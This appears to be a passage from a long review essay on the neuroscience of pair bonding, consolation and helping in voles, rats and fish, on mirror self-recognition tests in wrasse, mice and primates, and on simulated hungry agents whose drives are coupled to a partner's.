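*The Neurobiology of Love and Pair Bonding from Human and Animal Perspectives* describes the standard measure, the partner preference test. Experimenters tether a vole's partner at one end of a three-chambered box and a stranger of the partner's sex at the other. They let the vole roam, and time how long it huddles with each. Bonded prairie voles spend more time with the partner. Meadow voles, close relatives that do not pair off, spend little time with either animal.

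A vole might huddle with its partner only because it is wary of strangers, so researchers also record whether it attacks an unfamiliar vole of the opposite sex, a potential mate. *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* counts this aggression as part of the bond, along with distress at separation. The bond also includes a preference for mating with the partner, though bonded voles do not mate exclusively with it.

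Huddling takes little effort, so it does not show how hard a vole will work to reach its partner. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects the selective nature of pair bonds*, Pierce, Protter and colleagues (2024) had bonded voles climb a mesh barrier or press levers. One lever opened a door to the partner and another opened a door to a stranger, and the voles pressed both about equally often. An earlier experiment had found the same when pressing was easy and the voles did not have to choose between the two animals. Once through the door, however, the voles huddled with the partner and mostly inspected the stranger from a distance, so measuring only lever presses would have missed their preference.

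### How the bond forms

A bond usually begins when a male and a female live together and mate. A week together is enough, and mating helps but is not necessary. Mating releases dopamine, a signalling chemical involved in learning about rewards and seeking them, in the nucleus accumbens. Dopamine acts through two families of receptors, D1 and D2. In the drug experiments that Pierce and colleagues review, blocking D2 receptors while voles were first mating prevented them from forming a preference for their partner. Blocking D1 receptors did not, and stimulating them could interfere with bonding.

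Reward alone could make a vole keen on mating, or on voles in general. To become attached to one vole, it must also recognise that vole. Oxytocin seems to help with this, though much of the evidence comes from mice. *A narrative review on oxytocin* reports that mice that cannot make oxytocin do not recognise their littermates even after repeated meetings, and that a dose of oxytocin restores the ability.

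Oxytocin and vasopressin, a closely related hormone, are also thought to link the recognised individual with the reward. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* reports that infusing oxytocin into females' brains made them prefer a partner to a stranger, and that a drug that blocks oxytocin stopped this. In males, blocking one type of vasopressin receptor before mating prevented both the preference and the aggression towards strangers. The usual explanation is that the partner's smell and other cues come to predict reward because the vole encounters them during mating and contact, while these hormones are active.

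The brain continues to change after a bond forms. *Neural Processing of Facial Attractiveness and Romantic Love* reports that male voles had more D1 receptors in the accumbens after two weeks with a female, but not after 24 hours. Since stimulating these receptors hinders new bonds and increases aggression towards strangers, the increase may help keep an established bond exclusive. *Dopamine and opioid systems interact within the nucleus accumbens* reports that electrical stimulation released more dopamine in the outer part of the accumbens in bonded voles than in unbonded ones, by 34% in males and 99% in females.

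### Voles without oxytocin receptors

This account comes mostly from experiments with drugs, and it predicts that a vole without oxytocin receptors will be bad at forming a bond. Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*. They used gene editing to create three lines of voles, each with a different mutation that disabled the receptor, and confirmed that a substance that normally binds to the receptor did not bind in their brains. They then housed each vole with a normal animal of the opposite sex for a week.

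Males and females of all three lines huddled more with their partners than with strangers, in two kinds of test box. They also generally attacked strangers, as normal voles do, but males of one line were not significantly more aggressive to strangers than to their partners. Mothers without the receptor nursed some of their pups to weaning, though their pups were lighter and fewer survived. In mice, the same mutation stops milk release completely and the pups die.

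So a vole can become attached without ever having had an oxytocin receptor. The receptor may still contribute to attachment in normal voles, because a brain that develops without it may rely on other pathways, and oxytocin can also act through a vasopressin receptor. Berendzen and colleagues looked for a compensating rise in oxytocin or vasopressin and found none, but they could have missed subtler changes. Alternatively, the drugs in the older experiments may have affected something besides their intended target. Removing the receptor from adult voles would help decide between these explanations, because an adult brain would have less opportunity to compensate.

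### Dopamine for a partner and for a stranger

Pierce and colleagues used a fluorescent sensor to record dopamine in the accumbens of 11 bonded voles while the voles worked the two levers. The voles pressed equally often for partner and stranger, but they released more dopamine when pressing for the partner and when the partner's door opened. The movements were the same for both levers, so the difference must come from whom the vole expected to meet. The voles also released more dopamine while sniffing or huddling with the partner than with a stranger. Access to the partner produced more dopamine than food did.

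When the team blocked D1 receptors, voles pressed less for both animals and tried less often to climb the barrier to their partner. But they still preferred to huddle with the partner when it was within easy reach. Blocking D2 receptors did not weaken this preference either. So dopamine seems to matter for forming the bond and for making an effort to reach the partner, but an established preference can last for at least an hour or so without normal dopamine signalling.

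After four weeks apart, the voles no longer released extra dopamine for the partner, while their dopamine release for a stranger had not changed. They still huddled and made contact more often with the old partner, so they had not forgotten it. The team suggests that the partner had lost some of its value, which may free a vole to bond again. No comparison group stayed together for the same four weeks, so part of the drop could be due to the passage of time.

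Newer experiments on male mandarin voles, which also form pairs, fit the same account. *Different roles of D1/D2 medium spiny neurons in the nucleus accumbens* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that males released more dopamine on meeting their partner after a week of living together. When a male sniffed his partner, cells with D1 receptors became more active and cells with D2 receptors became less active. Suppressing the D2 cells that connect to the ventral pallidum, another part of the reward system, strengthened bonding, and activating them weakened it. Changing the cells' activity in this way gives better evidence of cause than recording dopamine, though only for males.

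### What reward learning leaves out

Reward learning explains a vole's loyalty to its partner well. The vole gets something rewarding in the company of one animal, learns to expect it from that animal, and works to get it again. Its reward predictor, the learned estimate of how much reward a situation will bring, gives the partner a higher value than a stranger. This process doesn't require the vole to represent itself.

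Meadow voles also mate and can learn from reward, but they do not pair off. They must therefore differ from prairie voles in what they find rewarding or in how their brains connect reward with an individual. *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals* makes a similar comparison with montane voles, which mate with many partners. Prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors in reward circuits, whereas montane voles' receptors are concentrated in areas that control inborn sexual behaviour. Evolution has set up these two species to learn different things from similar experiences. Given what Berendzen's team found, though, the receptors are unlikely to be the whole difference.

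Vole bonds also don't persist quite as one would expect if voles were simple reward learners. Such a learner should stay with a partner only until it finds a better one, and should sometimes try a stranger to find out, but a bonded vole attacks strangers. The rise in D1 receptors looks more like a change in the vole's willingness to consider anyone else than a revised estimate of its partner's value. Simple reward learning doesn't easily explain the effect of separation either. A simple learner lowers its estimate of a partner when it meets the partner and gets less reward than it expected, but these voles had not met their partners for a month. To explain the effect, one would have to add that values fade with disuse.

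The other gap is that learning about reward does not by itself enable a vole to tell its partner from other voles, though remembering the partner's smell is enough for that.

### Voles that groom a stressed partner

In 2016, a team at Emory University tested whether prairie voles also console one another. The team separated two voles that lived together and gave one of them five mild footshocks, each paired with a tone, over 24 minutes. Its companion did not see this and had never been shocked itself. When the two were reunited, the companion began grooming the stressed vole sooner than usual and groomed it for longer. After a separation without shocks, it groomed no more than normal.

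The grooming seemed to calm the stressed voles. Stressed voles that rested alone were later more anxious in a maze than unstressed voles, but those that spent the same few minutes with their companion were not. Meadow voles did not groom a stressed companion more than an unstressed one.

Prairie voles consoled mates, siblings and unrelated cagemates, but not strangers, even though they groomed strangers about as much as the others when nobody was stressed. Consolation therefore extends beyond the pair bond. But if signs of distress triggered the grooming automatically, the voles should have consoled strangers too. We cannot tell from the grooming alone whether they failed to catch a stranger's distress or caught it and did nothing.

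There is good evidence that prairie voles catch stress from familiar companions, a form of emotional contagion. They groomed themselves more when the stressed vole did, and froze along with it when it heard the tone that had accompanied its shocks. In pairs that met through a clear perforated barrier, the two animals' levels of corticosterone, a stress hormone, matched closely. One vole's level accounted for 82% of the variation in the other's, though this figure comes from only nine pairs. After a separation without shocks, it accounted for almost none.

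Companions that could touch the stressed vole showed no rise in corticosterone, and the team suggests that consoling it may have calmed them too. If so, a vole might groom its partner for its own relief, as a rat might open a trap. The team argues that stress alone doesn't explain the grooming, because the shocked voles were also stressed but groomed their companions no more than before. It takes this as a sign that voles distinguish their own distress from another's.

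That is a strong conclusion to draw from this result. The shocked vole had been through something much worse than its companion had, and it came back to an animal that had not been hurt. The two voles differed in how stressed they were and in what they saw and smelled. Either difference could explain why one groomed and the other did not, even if nothing in the brain marked whose distress it was. The voles did groom the right animal, which takes some self–other distinction, but perhaps no more than noticing where the smell of fear is coming from.

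The anterior cingulate cortex was more active in voles that met a stressed companion than in those that met an unstressed one, even when a barrier prevented grooming. The nucleus accumbens showed no such difference. Injecting an oxytocin blocker into the cingulate stopped consolation, while injecting it into a neighbouring region had no effect. Injecting the blocker into the brain's fluid-filled space stopped consolation but not ordinary grooming, so the drug had not just made the voles unsociable.

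These results point to the same region that responds to others' pain in rats, though the doubt Berendzen's team raised about bonding also applies to the drug experiments. Serotonin is involved too. In *Dorsal raphe nucleus to anterior cingulate cortex 5-HTergic neural circuit modulates consolation* (2021), Li, Zhang and colleagues reduced consolation in mandarin voles by silencing the connections that bring serotonin to the cingulate. Prairie voles also help companions in ways other than grooming. In Kitano, Yamagishi and colleagues' *Helping behavior in prairie voles* (2022), the voles learned to open a door for a companion soaked in water, but not for a dry one.

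*A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving* (2026), a commentary on recent experiments by Geng and colleagues, suggests how shared distress might lead an animal to help a companion, even though keeping away would be easier. An animal that sees a familiar companion in pain enters a similar state, and vasopressin activates cells in its amygdala. These cells excite the ventral tegmental area, one of the brain's main sources of dopamine, and the animal grooms its companion and licks the injury. Stress hormone levels fall in both animals, and the dopamine may make the helper more likely to help again. If this is right, shared distress starts the care and reward learning helps to maintain it.

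### Which rats a rat will free

Loyalty can also be to a group, and researchers have tested whether animals favour those who resemble themselves. In 2014, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues repeated the 2011 tube test with white rats and black-hooded rats, two laboratory strains that look different. The free rat was always a white male.

| Free rat's history | Trapped rat | Regular openers |
|---|---|---|
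| Lived with a white rat | That white rat | 6 of 8 |
| Lived with a white rat | White stranger | 10 of 12 |
| Lived with a hooded rat | That hooded rat | 5 of 7 |
| Had never met a hooded rat | Hooded stranger | 4 of 16 |
| Had once lived with a hooded rat for two weeks | Hooded stranger | 8 of 12 |
| Raised by hooded rats from birth | Hooded stranger | 5 of 8 |
| Raised by hooded rats from birth | White stranger | 1 of 8 |

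Rats freed strangers of a familiar strain about as readily as they freed cagemates, so they were partial to a strain rather than loyal to an individual. Two weeks with one hooded rat was enough for a rat to start helping hooded rats in general.

The most informative rats were the fostered ones, white pups that the team moved into hooded litters as newborns. Most of them never saw another white rat until the experiment, when they were two months old, though they had been smelling and grooming their own white bodies all that time. If they had decided whom to help by comparing others with themselves, they should have freed the white strangers. They mostly freed hooded rats, as we would expect if they chose by the type of rat they had grown up with. The only fostered rat that regularly freed white strangers was also the only one that had been with another white pup after its eyes opened.

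Fostered rats were more anxious than other rats and slower to start opening the tube, but general anxiety does not explain why they helped one strain and not the other. The small groups are a bigger worry. Fisher's exact test, which suits groups of eight better than the team's chi-squared test, gives about a 12% probability of a gap this wide arising by chance. The experiment with the two-week cagemates makes the result more believable, because it also changed whom rats helped by changing only whom they had lived with.

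A memory of familiar smells explains the fostered rat's choice as well as a self-model does, and it doesn't require the rat to classify itself. Still, the rat may have come to think of itself as a hooded rat, and living in a hooded nest may even make it smell like one. The result also leaves open how rats understand distress. A rat might use its own feelings to recognise that another rat is in trouble and use familiarity to decide whether to help.

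### Noticing distress and acting on it

Ben-Ami Bartal, Breton and colleagues (2021), in *Neural correlates of ingroup bias for prosociality in rats*, looked for these two processes in the brain. Six of eight rats came to regularly open a tube to free a trapped cagemate of their own strain, but none of eight did so for a stranger of an unfamiliar strain. In the last session the team latched the tube shut, so both groups spent the whole session near a trapped rat, and then counted the brain cells that had recently been active.

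The anterior cingulate and the insula were more active in tested rats than in untested ones, whichever strain was in the tube. The accumbens was more active only when the trapped rat was a cagemate, and rats with more activity there had opened the door more often. In 2014, the researchers had suggested that rats are less aroused when the trapped rat is from an unfamiliar strain. The 2021 results fit better with the idea that rats register the trouble in both cases but are motivated to help only cagemates. However, activity in the cingulate does not prove that a rat shares the other's distress, since the region could also be responding to an unusual and interesting event.

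Breton, Eisner and colleagues (2022), in *Neural activation associated with outgroup helping in adolescent rats*, found that the bias toward familiar strains appeared only in adults, while adolescents freed rats of both familiar and unfamiliar strains. Young rats evidently do not need to learn a strain's smell before they will help.

One experiment suggests that the bias may affect whose company rats want rather than whom they will help. In *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping*, Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026) changed the arena so that the freed rat escaped behind a clear, perforated divider. Five of eight rats became regular openers for a cagemate, and four of eight did for a stranger of an unfamiliar strain. None of eight learned to open an empty tube. In a second set of 56 rats, this time of both sexes, about half became openers, and again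 it made no significant difference who was trapped.

The accumbens was no more active in these rats than in untested ones. When the team suppressed it with a drug-controlled genetic switch, rats still freed others but were less affectionate towards them. The accumbens activity seen in 2021 may therefore have reflected the prospect of joining a familiar rat, and the rats that left a hooded stranger in its tube in 2014 may have been avoiding its company. Consistent with this, rats that did not help in the earlier experiment fought more with the trapped rat once it was out.

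Some bias may have remained. In the first set, rats freed their cagemates more quickly and more often over the days but showed no clear improvement with strangers, and groups of eight are too small to reveal a modest difference. The rats could also still see and smell one another through the divider. Even so, the result makes it harder to explain all helping in rats by the wish for company, because these rats had never learned that opening the door would bring them together. The rats in the 2011 test without contact had learned this, which weakened that test.

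### What a loyal animal has to represent

To stay with its partner, a vole has to recognise it, value it above others and be able to reach it. Climbing a barrier requires a model of its body, and a vole that seeks out its partner when lonely may represent its own need. But the vole does not have to know itself as an individual or compare its partner with itself. A rat needs even less to favour a strain, because familiarity with the smell of a past cagemate is enough.

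Consolation is slightly stronger evidence for self-modelling, because a vole's own stress response tracks its companion's. At most, this requires the vole to model its own feelings. Like the rats' pain cells, it does not show that the vole knows whose distress it is. Voles and rats may still have richer self-models, but their loyalty is weak evidence for them.

A harder test would remove the signs of distress. Suppose a vole learned from its own experience that a certain chamber delivers shocks, then watched its partner go in and come out looking, sounding and smelling calm. If the vole groomed its partner more than it did after the partner visited a harmless chamber, it would be responding to what it knew had happened in the shock chamber, and the obvious source of that knowledge would be its own experience of being shocked.

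## Fish and mice tested for self-recognition

Wagner's mice and rats are counterexamples only if they have no self-model. A species that clearly had empathy but no self-model would be better evidence. Researchers have looked for self-recognition in fish, mice and monkeys, and some of these animals also respond to one another's distress.

### Samin's fish scan

Samin came up with his proposed brain scan in a couple of minutes and expected it to have problems. A researcher would scan a fish's brain while it looked at its own young, a parent of another species with its young, those young alone, and a blank or random scene for comparison. The researcher would first find the circuits that respond to the fish's own young. If those circuits responded more to the other parent with its young than to the young alone, Samin would take this as evidence that the fish shares some of the parent's feeling.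 In *It's OK to eat shrimp*, he reports that a couple of people offered to bet at even odds that fish would pass, and says he would gladly bet against them.

A circuit that only detects a type of scene could produce the same result. In species whose parents guard the brood together, a fish often sees its own young gathered around its mate. Circuits that respond to this sight might also respond to another, similar-looking family, and respond less to young without an adult. The fish would then be recognising "parent with young" as a visual category, as it recognises food, without feeling anything on the other parent's behalf.

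The rat recordings largely avoid this problem. Carrillo's team compared the sight and sound of another rat's shock with a laser on the observer's own skin, and the two have little in common except pain. Samin compares one sight with another, so the design doesn't separately measure the fish's own parental feeling. The design would be more convincing if Samin identified the circuits while the fish tended its brood in the dark, then checked that silencing those circuits made the fish a worse parent.

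A commenter also objected that many fish hardly look after their young. Samin agreed that the experiment would be uninformative for a species with no feeling for its young, and asked when else fish might feel empathy. Situations involving fear are an obvious candidate.

### Fear that spreads between zebrafish

In *Evolutionarily conserved role of oxytocin in social fear contagion in zebrafish* (2023), Ibukun Akinrinade and colleagues let zebrafish watch others behaving as if in danger. Normal observers froze too. Mutant observers that lacked oxytocin or its receptor did not, and a dose of oxytocin restored the response in fish that could not make their own. *The Role of Oxytocin in Early-Life-Stress-Related Neuropsychiatric Disorders* therefore calls oxytocin "necessary and sufficient" for the spread of fear in zebrafish. "Sufficient" here means that supplying the missing hormone restores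 the response, not that the hormone alone frightens fish.

The result in mice is similar. According to *Oxytocin enhances observational fear in mice*, oxytocin strengthened the fear that mice caught from one another, and a drug that blocks its receptor prevented it. Neither changed how mice learned to fear something that had hurt them directly, so the hormone seems to affect the social part of the process.

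Akinrinade's team found that after zebrafish had frozen in response to their neighbours freezing, normal fish later paid more attention to the fish that had been distressed, which simple copying would not explain. Calm can also spread. *Emotions spread like contagious diseases* describes an experiment in which some zebrafish received citalopram, a drug that reduces anxiety. They moved away from the bottom of the tank, where frightened zebrafish hide, and their untreated tankmates became less anxious too. This is weaker evidence of a shared state, because a calm fish also gives its neighbours fewer signs of danger to react to.

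None of this requires concern for the other fish. Keysers and Gazzola point out that emotional contagion could have evolved for purely selfish reasons, as a warning of danger. Zebrafish are good evidence that contagion is old and widespread, but to use them as an example of empathy without self-recognition, we would also need to know that they cannot recognise themselves. The fish that researchers have tested most thoroughly for self-recognition is a different species.

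### Cleaner wrasse at the mirror

Samin wrote that he would not eat any animal that passes the mirror test, and a commenter replied that cleaner wrasse pass it. These small reef fish eat parasites off the skin of larger fish, so they have a reason to notice small dark spots. Like many fish, they scrape themselves against rock or sand to remove an irritant, so they can respond to a mark without hands to touch it.

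In *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019) gave ten wild-caught wrasse a mirror. Seven attacked their reflection at first, then over the next few days began making odd movements in front of it, such as swimming upside down, which they never made towards a real fish behind glass. The team later injected a brown mark, one millimetre by two, under the throat skin of four fish. Three of the four scraped their throats on the bottom of the tank, 37 times in all. None did so when the mark was transparent, or when the mark was brown but a screen covered the mirror.

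Gallup rejected the result. He told National Geographic that a fish might mistake its reflection for another fish and scrape its throat to alert that fish to a parasite. In Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?* he objected that wrasse have a hardwired interest in marks like these, and that only chimpanzees, orangutans and humans had convincingly recognised themselves. According to Distillations' *Extended Family* (2026), he and James Anderson argued in 2020 that scraping could be an instinctive response to a mark on another fish, much as people yawn when others yawn, and that the posing might be an attempt to get the "other fish" to show its parasites. They also suspected that the wrasse could feel the injected mark, and asked for more animals and better controls.

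*Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (2022) reports the team's answer.

| What the marked fish saw | Fish tested | Fish that scraped their throats |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror, brown mark | 14 | 14 |
| No mirror, brown mark | 14 | 0 |
| Mirror, blue or green mark | 6 | 0 |
| Another fish with a brown mark, behind glass | 6 | 0 |
| Mirror for the first time, brown mark | 9 | 5 |

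The fourth row is the best reply to Gallup. If wrasse scrape to signal to another fish, or because seeing a mark on another fish triggers it, they should have scraped when they saw a real marked fish, but they did not. The six fish in this test had brown marks themselves and had already scraped in front of a mirror. The team also injected some marks deeper, where they probably itched or hurt, and those fish scraped with or without a mirror. Fish with the usual shallow mark never scraped their throats without a mirror, so they probably could not feel the mark, though a faint sensation might still have mattered when combined with what they saw.

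The result in the third row fits both explanations. Kohda's team thinks that a wrasse also recognises itself when the mark is blue but has no reason to remove it. Gallup can reply that the fish reacts only because of an inborn response to parasites. In both explanations, the fish reacts only to a mark that looks like a parasite, so varying the colour cannot show which is right.

The fish may instead match the movements in the mirror to its own without having a mental image of itself, as the psychologist Robert Mitchell suggested about chimpanzees in the 1990s. To test this, the team used photographs, which do not move. *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces* reports that wrasse that had never seen a mirror attacked photographs of themselves and of strangers. After they had lived with a mirror and passed the mark test, they attacked their own photograph less than a stranger's.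 All ten fish had passed, according to *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (2023). Aggression may have dropped only because the face had become familiar. But Distillations adds that wrasse scraped their throats after seeing a picture with their own face and a marked throat, and not when the face was another fish's, which familiarity does not easily explain. Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024) go further in *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size* and credit the fish with a mental image of their own bodies.

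Researchers have interpreted the result in the last row of the table in opposite ways. Gallup and Anderson had argued that an animal new to mirrors should not pass at once, because it has had no time to work out whose reflection it sees. In 2022 Kohda's team admitted that sceptics would count the five newcomers against self-recognition. In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) marked nine more wrasse before they had ever seen a mirror, and six scraped within two hours. This time the team argued from this speed that the fish were self-aware before they met the mirror, since learning by association would be slow.

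That argument is weak, because a fish can learn a lot from an hour in front of a reflection that copies its every movement. The order of events is more persuasive. Each fish stopped attacking, then repeatedly approached and turned while apparently watching its reflection, and scraped only after this behavior had stopped. A reflex triggered by the sight of a parasite should have appeared while the fish was still attacking its reflection.

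Samin predicted that a marked wrasse would behave no differently towards a mirror than towards another fish with the same mark, especially if it had never seen a mirror. On current evidence, he was wrong. He promised to stop eating cleaner fish, and probably all fish, if someone independently replicated the work with good controls. The controls are now fairly good, but the experiments come from the same Osaka group and its collaborators.

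### What touching a mark proves

Even if every fish passed the mark test, it would still be unclear what the fish know. Heyes criticised the test in a 1995 reply to Gallup. Researchers had always watched the marked chimpanzees a few hours after an anaesthetic, first without the mirror and then with it. Heyes argued that chimpanzees often touch their faces and would do so more as the drug wore off, so some touches would land on the mark even if they did not recognise themselves.

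The mirror often made only a small difference. Heyes cites a study in which 30 chimpanzees averaged 2.5 touches to their marks in half an hour without a mirror and 3.9 in half an hour with one. In another, 11 chimpanzees averaged 3.3 touches without a mirror and 2.9 with one. Heyes proposed marking one ear and the opposite eyebrow, then comparing touches to the marked and unmarked sides, with and without a mirror.

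Her explanation fits the wrasse badly. Their throat-scraping was not an ordinary behaviour that increased as they woke up, because they never did it without a mirror, and they scraped the rest of their bodies about equally often throughout. Her other objection, that an animal can use a mirror to inspect its body without having a concept of itself, is harder to answer. In 2019, Kohda's team similarly thought the wrasse treated the reflection as part of its own body without being self-aware, and concluded that the test needed re-evaluation.

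According to Distillations, the psychologist Alain Morin distinguishes public self-awareness, which covers what others could also observe, such as one's size and appearance, from private self-awareness, which covers thoughts, emotions and goals. He now accepts that wrasse may have a visual self-concept but considers it a very limited form of self-awareness. The argument from empathy needs a wrasse to represent its own fear, and it could recognise its own throat without doing that.

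### Mice with a white spot

In 2023 Jun Yokose, Takashi Kitamura and colleagues reported a mark test on mice. They put white ink on the foreheads of black mice that were used to mirrors. The mice groomed their heads more when a mirror was present if the spot was large, but not if it was small or the ink was black. The team thinks that mice, unlike chimpanzees, need to feel the ink as well as see it.

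Upbringing mattered too. Black mice that had lived alone since weaning or been raised with white mice did not groom more at the mirror. The team also found cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, that were active during the mirror test. Disabling these cells stopped the extra grooming. Some of the same cells responded to the sight of other black mice.

A mouse that lives with mice that look like it may learn what it looks like itself or, more modestly, what a mouse normally looks like. On the more modest reading, a black mouse raised among white mice may see nothing wrong with white fur, and a mouse raised alone has no standard to compare with. The rats that grew up in hooded litters similarly chose whom to free by the type of rat they knew. The mouse would still have to connect the spot in the mirror with its own head, but the feel of the ink could tell it where to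 groom. A mouse that groomed a mark it could not feel would be much stronger evidence of self-recognition.

A mirror may also be the wrong test for an animal that depends on smell. Between 2014 and 2015, Alexandra Horowitz gave 36 dogs their own urine to sniff, and they sniffed it for much longer when she had altered it. A smell test might suit rodents better too, although an animal can find an altered smell interesting without knowing that the original was its own.

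### A rubber tail and a doubtful rat

There is better evidence that mice have a body model, the lowest grade of self-model. Makoto Wada and colleagues (2016), in *The Rubber Tail Illusion as Evidence of Body Ownership in Mice*, adapted a trick that makes people feel that a rubber hand is theirs. They stroked a mouse's tail and a rubber tail that it could see, either in time or out of time, and then grabbed the rubber tail. The mice reacted as though someone had grabbed their own tail, and did so more often when the strokes had been in time.

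If the movement of a hand had merely startled the mice, they should have reacted equally often in both cases. A mouse's brain seems to combine sight and touch to estimate where its body is, and the estimate can be wrong. But we can learn little from this about whether mice represent their own feelings.

Rats provide some evidence that animals model their own needs. In the 1980s, the psychologist Terry Davidson trained rats in a box where some received shocks only when hungry and others only when fed. They learned to freeze mainly in the state that predicted shock, although the box looked the same either way. The rats used an internal signal of hunger to predict whether they would be shocked, which is a minimal model of this kind. The experiment doesn't show whether rats use the same signal to understand a hungry companion.

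The highest grade, thinking about one's own thoughts, is much more doubtful. Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal (2007), in *Metacognition in the Rat*, had rats judge whether a noise was short or long. A correct answer earned a large helping of food and a wrong one earned nothing, but a rat could decline the test and take a small helping instead. Rats declined more often when the noise was of middling length and hard to classify. They also did worse on these hard noises when they had to answer than when they chose to. We would expect this if they knew when they were unsure.

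J. David Smith and colleagues showed in 2008 that a simple model could produce the same pattern without monitoring anything. Answering after a noise of middling length seldom earns much food, so an ordinary reward learner will come to prefer the small helping after hearing one. The same noise can also seem longer or shorter from trial to trial, and the learner will tend to answer when a hard noise happens to seem clearly short or long.

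Later experiments measured rats' uncertainty more directly. Adam Kepecs and colleagues gave rats mixtures of two odours to classify and made them wait for their reward. Cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, tracked how likely the choice was to be right, and rats waited longer after choices that were more likely to be right. Silencing the region disrupted the link between waiting time and accuracy but left the choices as accurate as before. So rats have a confidence signal that is separate from the decision. But this signal could be a prediction of reward, which a rat could use without thinking about its own mind.

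### Monkeys that console but fail at the mirror

De Waal, Dindo and colleagues (2005), in *The monkey in the mirror*, argued that mirror recognition and the more demanding forms of empathy go together. Apes recognise themselves and comfort victims of aggression, whereas monkeys had not clearly done either. They attributed both abilities to a sharper distinction between self and other, as Bischof-Köhler had for toddlers.

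They also doubted that monkeys simply see a stranger in the mirror. They showed eight female and six male capuchins a familiar monkey, a stranger and a mirror, each for 15 minutes on two occasions. Females made more eye contact with their reflection than with a stranger, and swayed and smacked their lips at it in a friendly way. Infants clung to their mothers most in front of a stranger, less in front of the mirror and least in front of a familiar monkey. Males were more ambivalent, squealing at the mirror and threatening strangers. The differences appeared within the first five minutes, and observers who did not know what a monkey was looking at could tell from its behaviour.

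De Waal and colleagues concluded that capuchins may have reached a stage between taking the reflection for another monkey and recognising themselves. But the reflection, unlike a real monkey, never threatens first and returns every friendly gesture at once. Five minutes is long enough for a capuchin to respond to this, so its behaviour could show a preference for being imitated more than an understanding of what a reflection is.

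Later evidence has weakened the link between mirror self-recognition and empathy. Distillations reports that stump-tailed macaques console distressed members of their group, but when Gallup tested the species in 1970, the monkeys treated their reflections as strangers. They appear to show empathic concern yet fail the mark test, which is a good counterexample to the claim that concern requires mirror self-recognition. It does not show that concern can exist without any self-model. Some rhesus monkeys that fail the standard test inspect themselves in a mirror when they have a head implant they can feel, so they may know their own bodies well enough but have trouble with mirrors.

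### If nearly every learner models itself

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with a view to AI safety, suggests a reason to expect self-models to be widespread among animals. In *Intuitive Self-Models* (2024) and the discussion that followed, he argues that a brain that learns by predicting what it will sense next has an incentive to build some model of itself, because much of what an animal senses depends on its actions and its state. Byrnes thinks this probably applies to octopuses, which plan flexibly, and to many other invertebrates.

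He adds that pressure to build a self-model does not guarantee that one will form. A learning system can miss a useful pattern, and an animal with a simple way of life may gain little from finding it. He also does not say that such a model would include hunger or fear, or mark them as the animal's own.

If he is broadly right, empathy becomes a poor guide to self-modelling because most species would have some self-model anyway. Suppose that 90% of species have one, instead of the invented 20% used earlier, and that 90% of those are empathic. If 60% of the remaining species are empathic too, observing empathy raises the probability of a self-model only from 90% to 93%. Even if just 9% of them are, the probability rises only to 99%. Samin's scan could then add little evidence about whether fish have a self-model, and could be useful only for studying the higher grades.

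Most of the species tested for empathy have not been tested for self-recognition. In the table, "disputed" covers both contested successes and failures that researchers interpret differently, and "untested" means that a direct test is hard to find. Any animal that moves probably has a rough body model, so the body-model column records only tests that go further, such as the rubber-tail test.

| Species | Emotional contagion | Empathic concern | Perspective-taking | Body model | Model of own needs and feelings | Mirror self-recognition | Thinking about own thoughts |
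|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Macaques | Shown | Disputed | Disputed | Shown | Untested | Disputed | Disputed |
| Capuchins | Untested | Disputed | Disputed | Untested | Untested | Disputed | Disputed |
| Rats | Shown | Disputed | Disputed | Untested | Shown | Untested | Disputed |
| Mice | Shown | Disputed | Untested | Shown | Untested | Disputed | Disputed |
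| Prairie voles | Shown | Disputed | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Zebrafish | Shown | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Cleaner wrasse | Untested | Untested | Disputed | Disputed | Untested | Disputed | Untested |

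## Learning agents that share food

Nobody can confirm that a vole or a wrasse has no self-model. Simulated agents are easier to study because their builder decides what they sense and what counts as reward, and can add or remove one feature at a time. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) did this with pairs of agents that get hungry. Their experiments are the closest thing to a direct test of Wagner's suggestion that reward learners living among other reward learners might become empathic.

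### Reward as relief from need

In these experiments, reward comes from the agent's own body. Each agent has an energy level and a set point, which is the level that suits it best. Its drive, D, measures how far it is from the set point, and its reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next, multiplied by a constant:

reward = β × (D before − D after).

An agent receives a reward when it eats while hungry, a penalty when it goes from fed to hungry, and nothing when it stays fed.

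The simplest game copies an experiment in which de Waal separated two brown capuchins with a mesh and found that a monkey with food would share it with one that had none. One agent, the possessor, has food at every step and must either eat it or pass it on. The other, the partner, cannot act. A fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step in which it gets no food, and a hungry agent stays hungry until it gets some. If either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row, the game restarts.

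Yoshida and Man trained four versions of the possessor. Two versions could see whether the partner was hungry. In two versions, the partner's need also counted as part of the possessor's own, at half weight:

D = D_self + 0.5 × D_partner.

In homeostatic coupling, the partner's hunger adds to the possessor's own drive. This resembles emotional contagion, and it also supplies the motive to help that defines empathic concern. Yoshida and Man describe coupling as affective empathy and seeing the partner's need as cognitive empathy. Seeing the need is less than perspective-taking, though, because the simulation gives the possessor that information directly.

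### The arithmetic of one step

Yoshida and Man set the drive at −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 for a fed agent and −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00 for a hungry one, a difference of about 2.94. Comparing the two actions over a single step illustrates what coupling changes, but it leaves out the later steps that a real learner takes into account.

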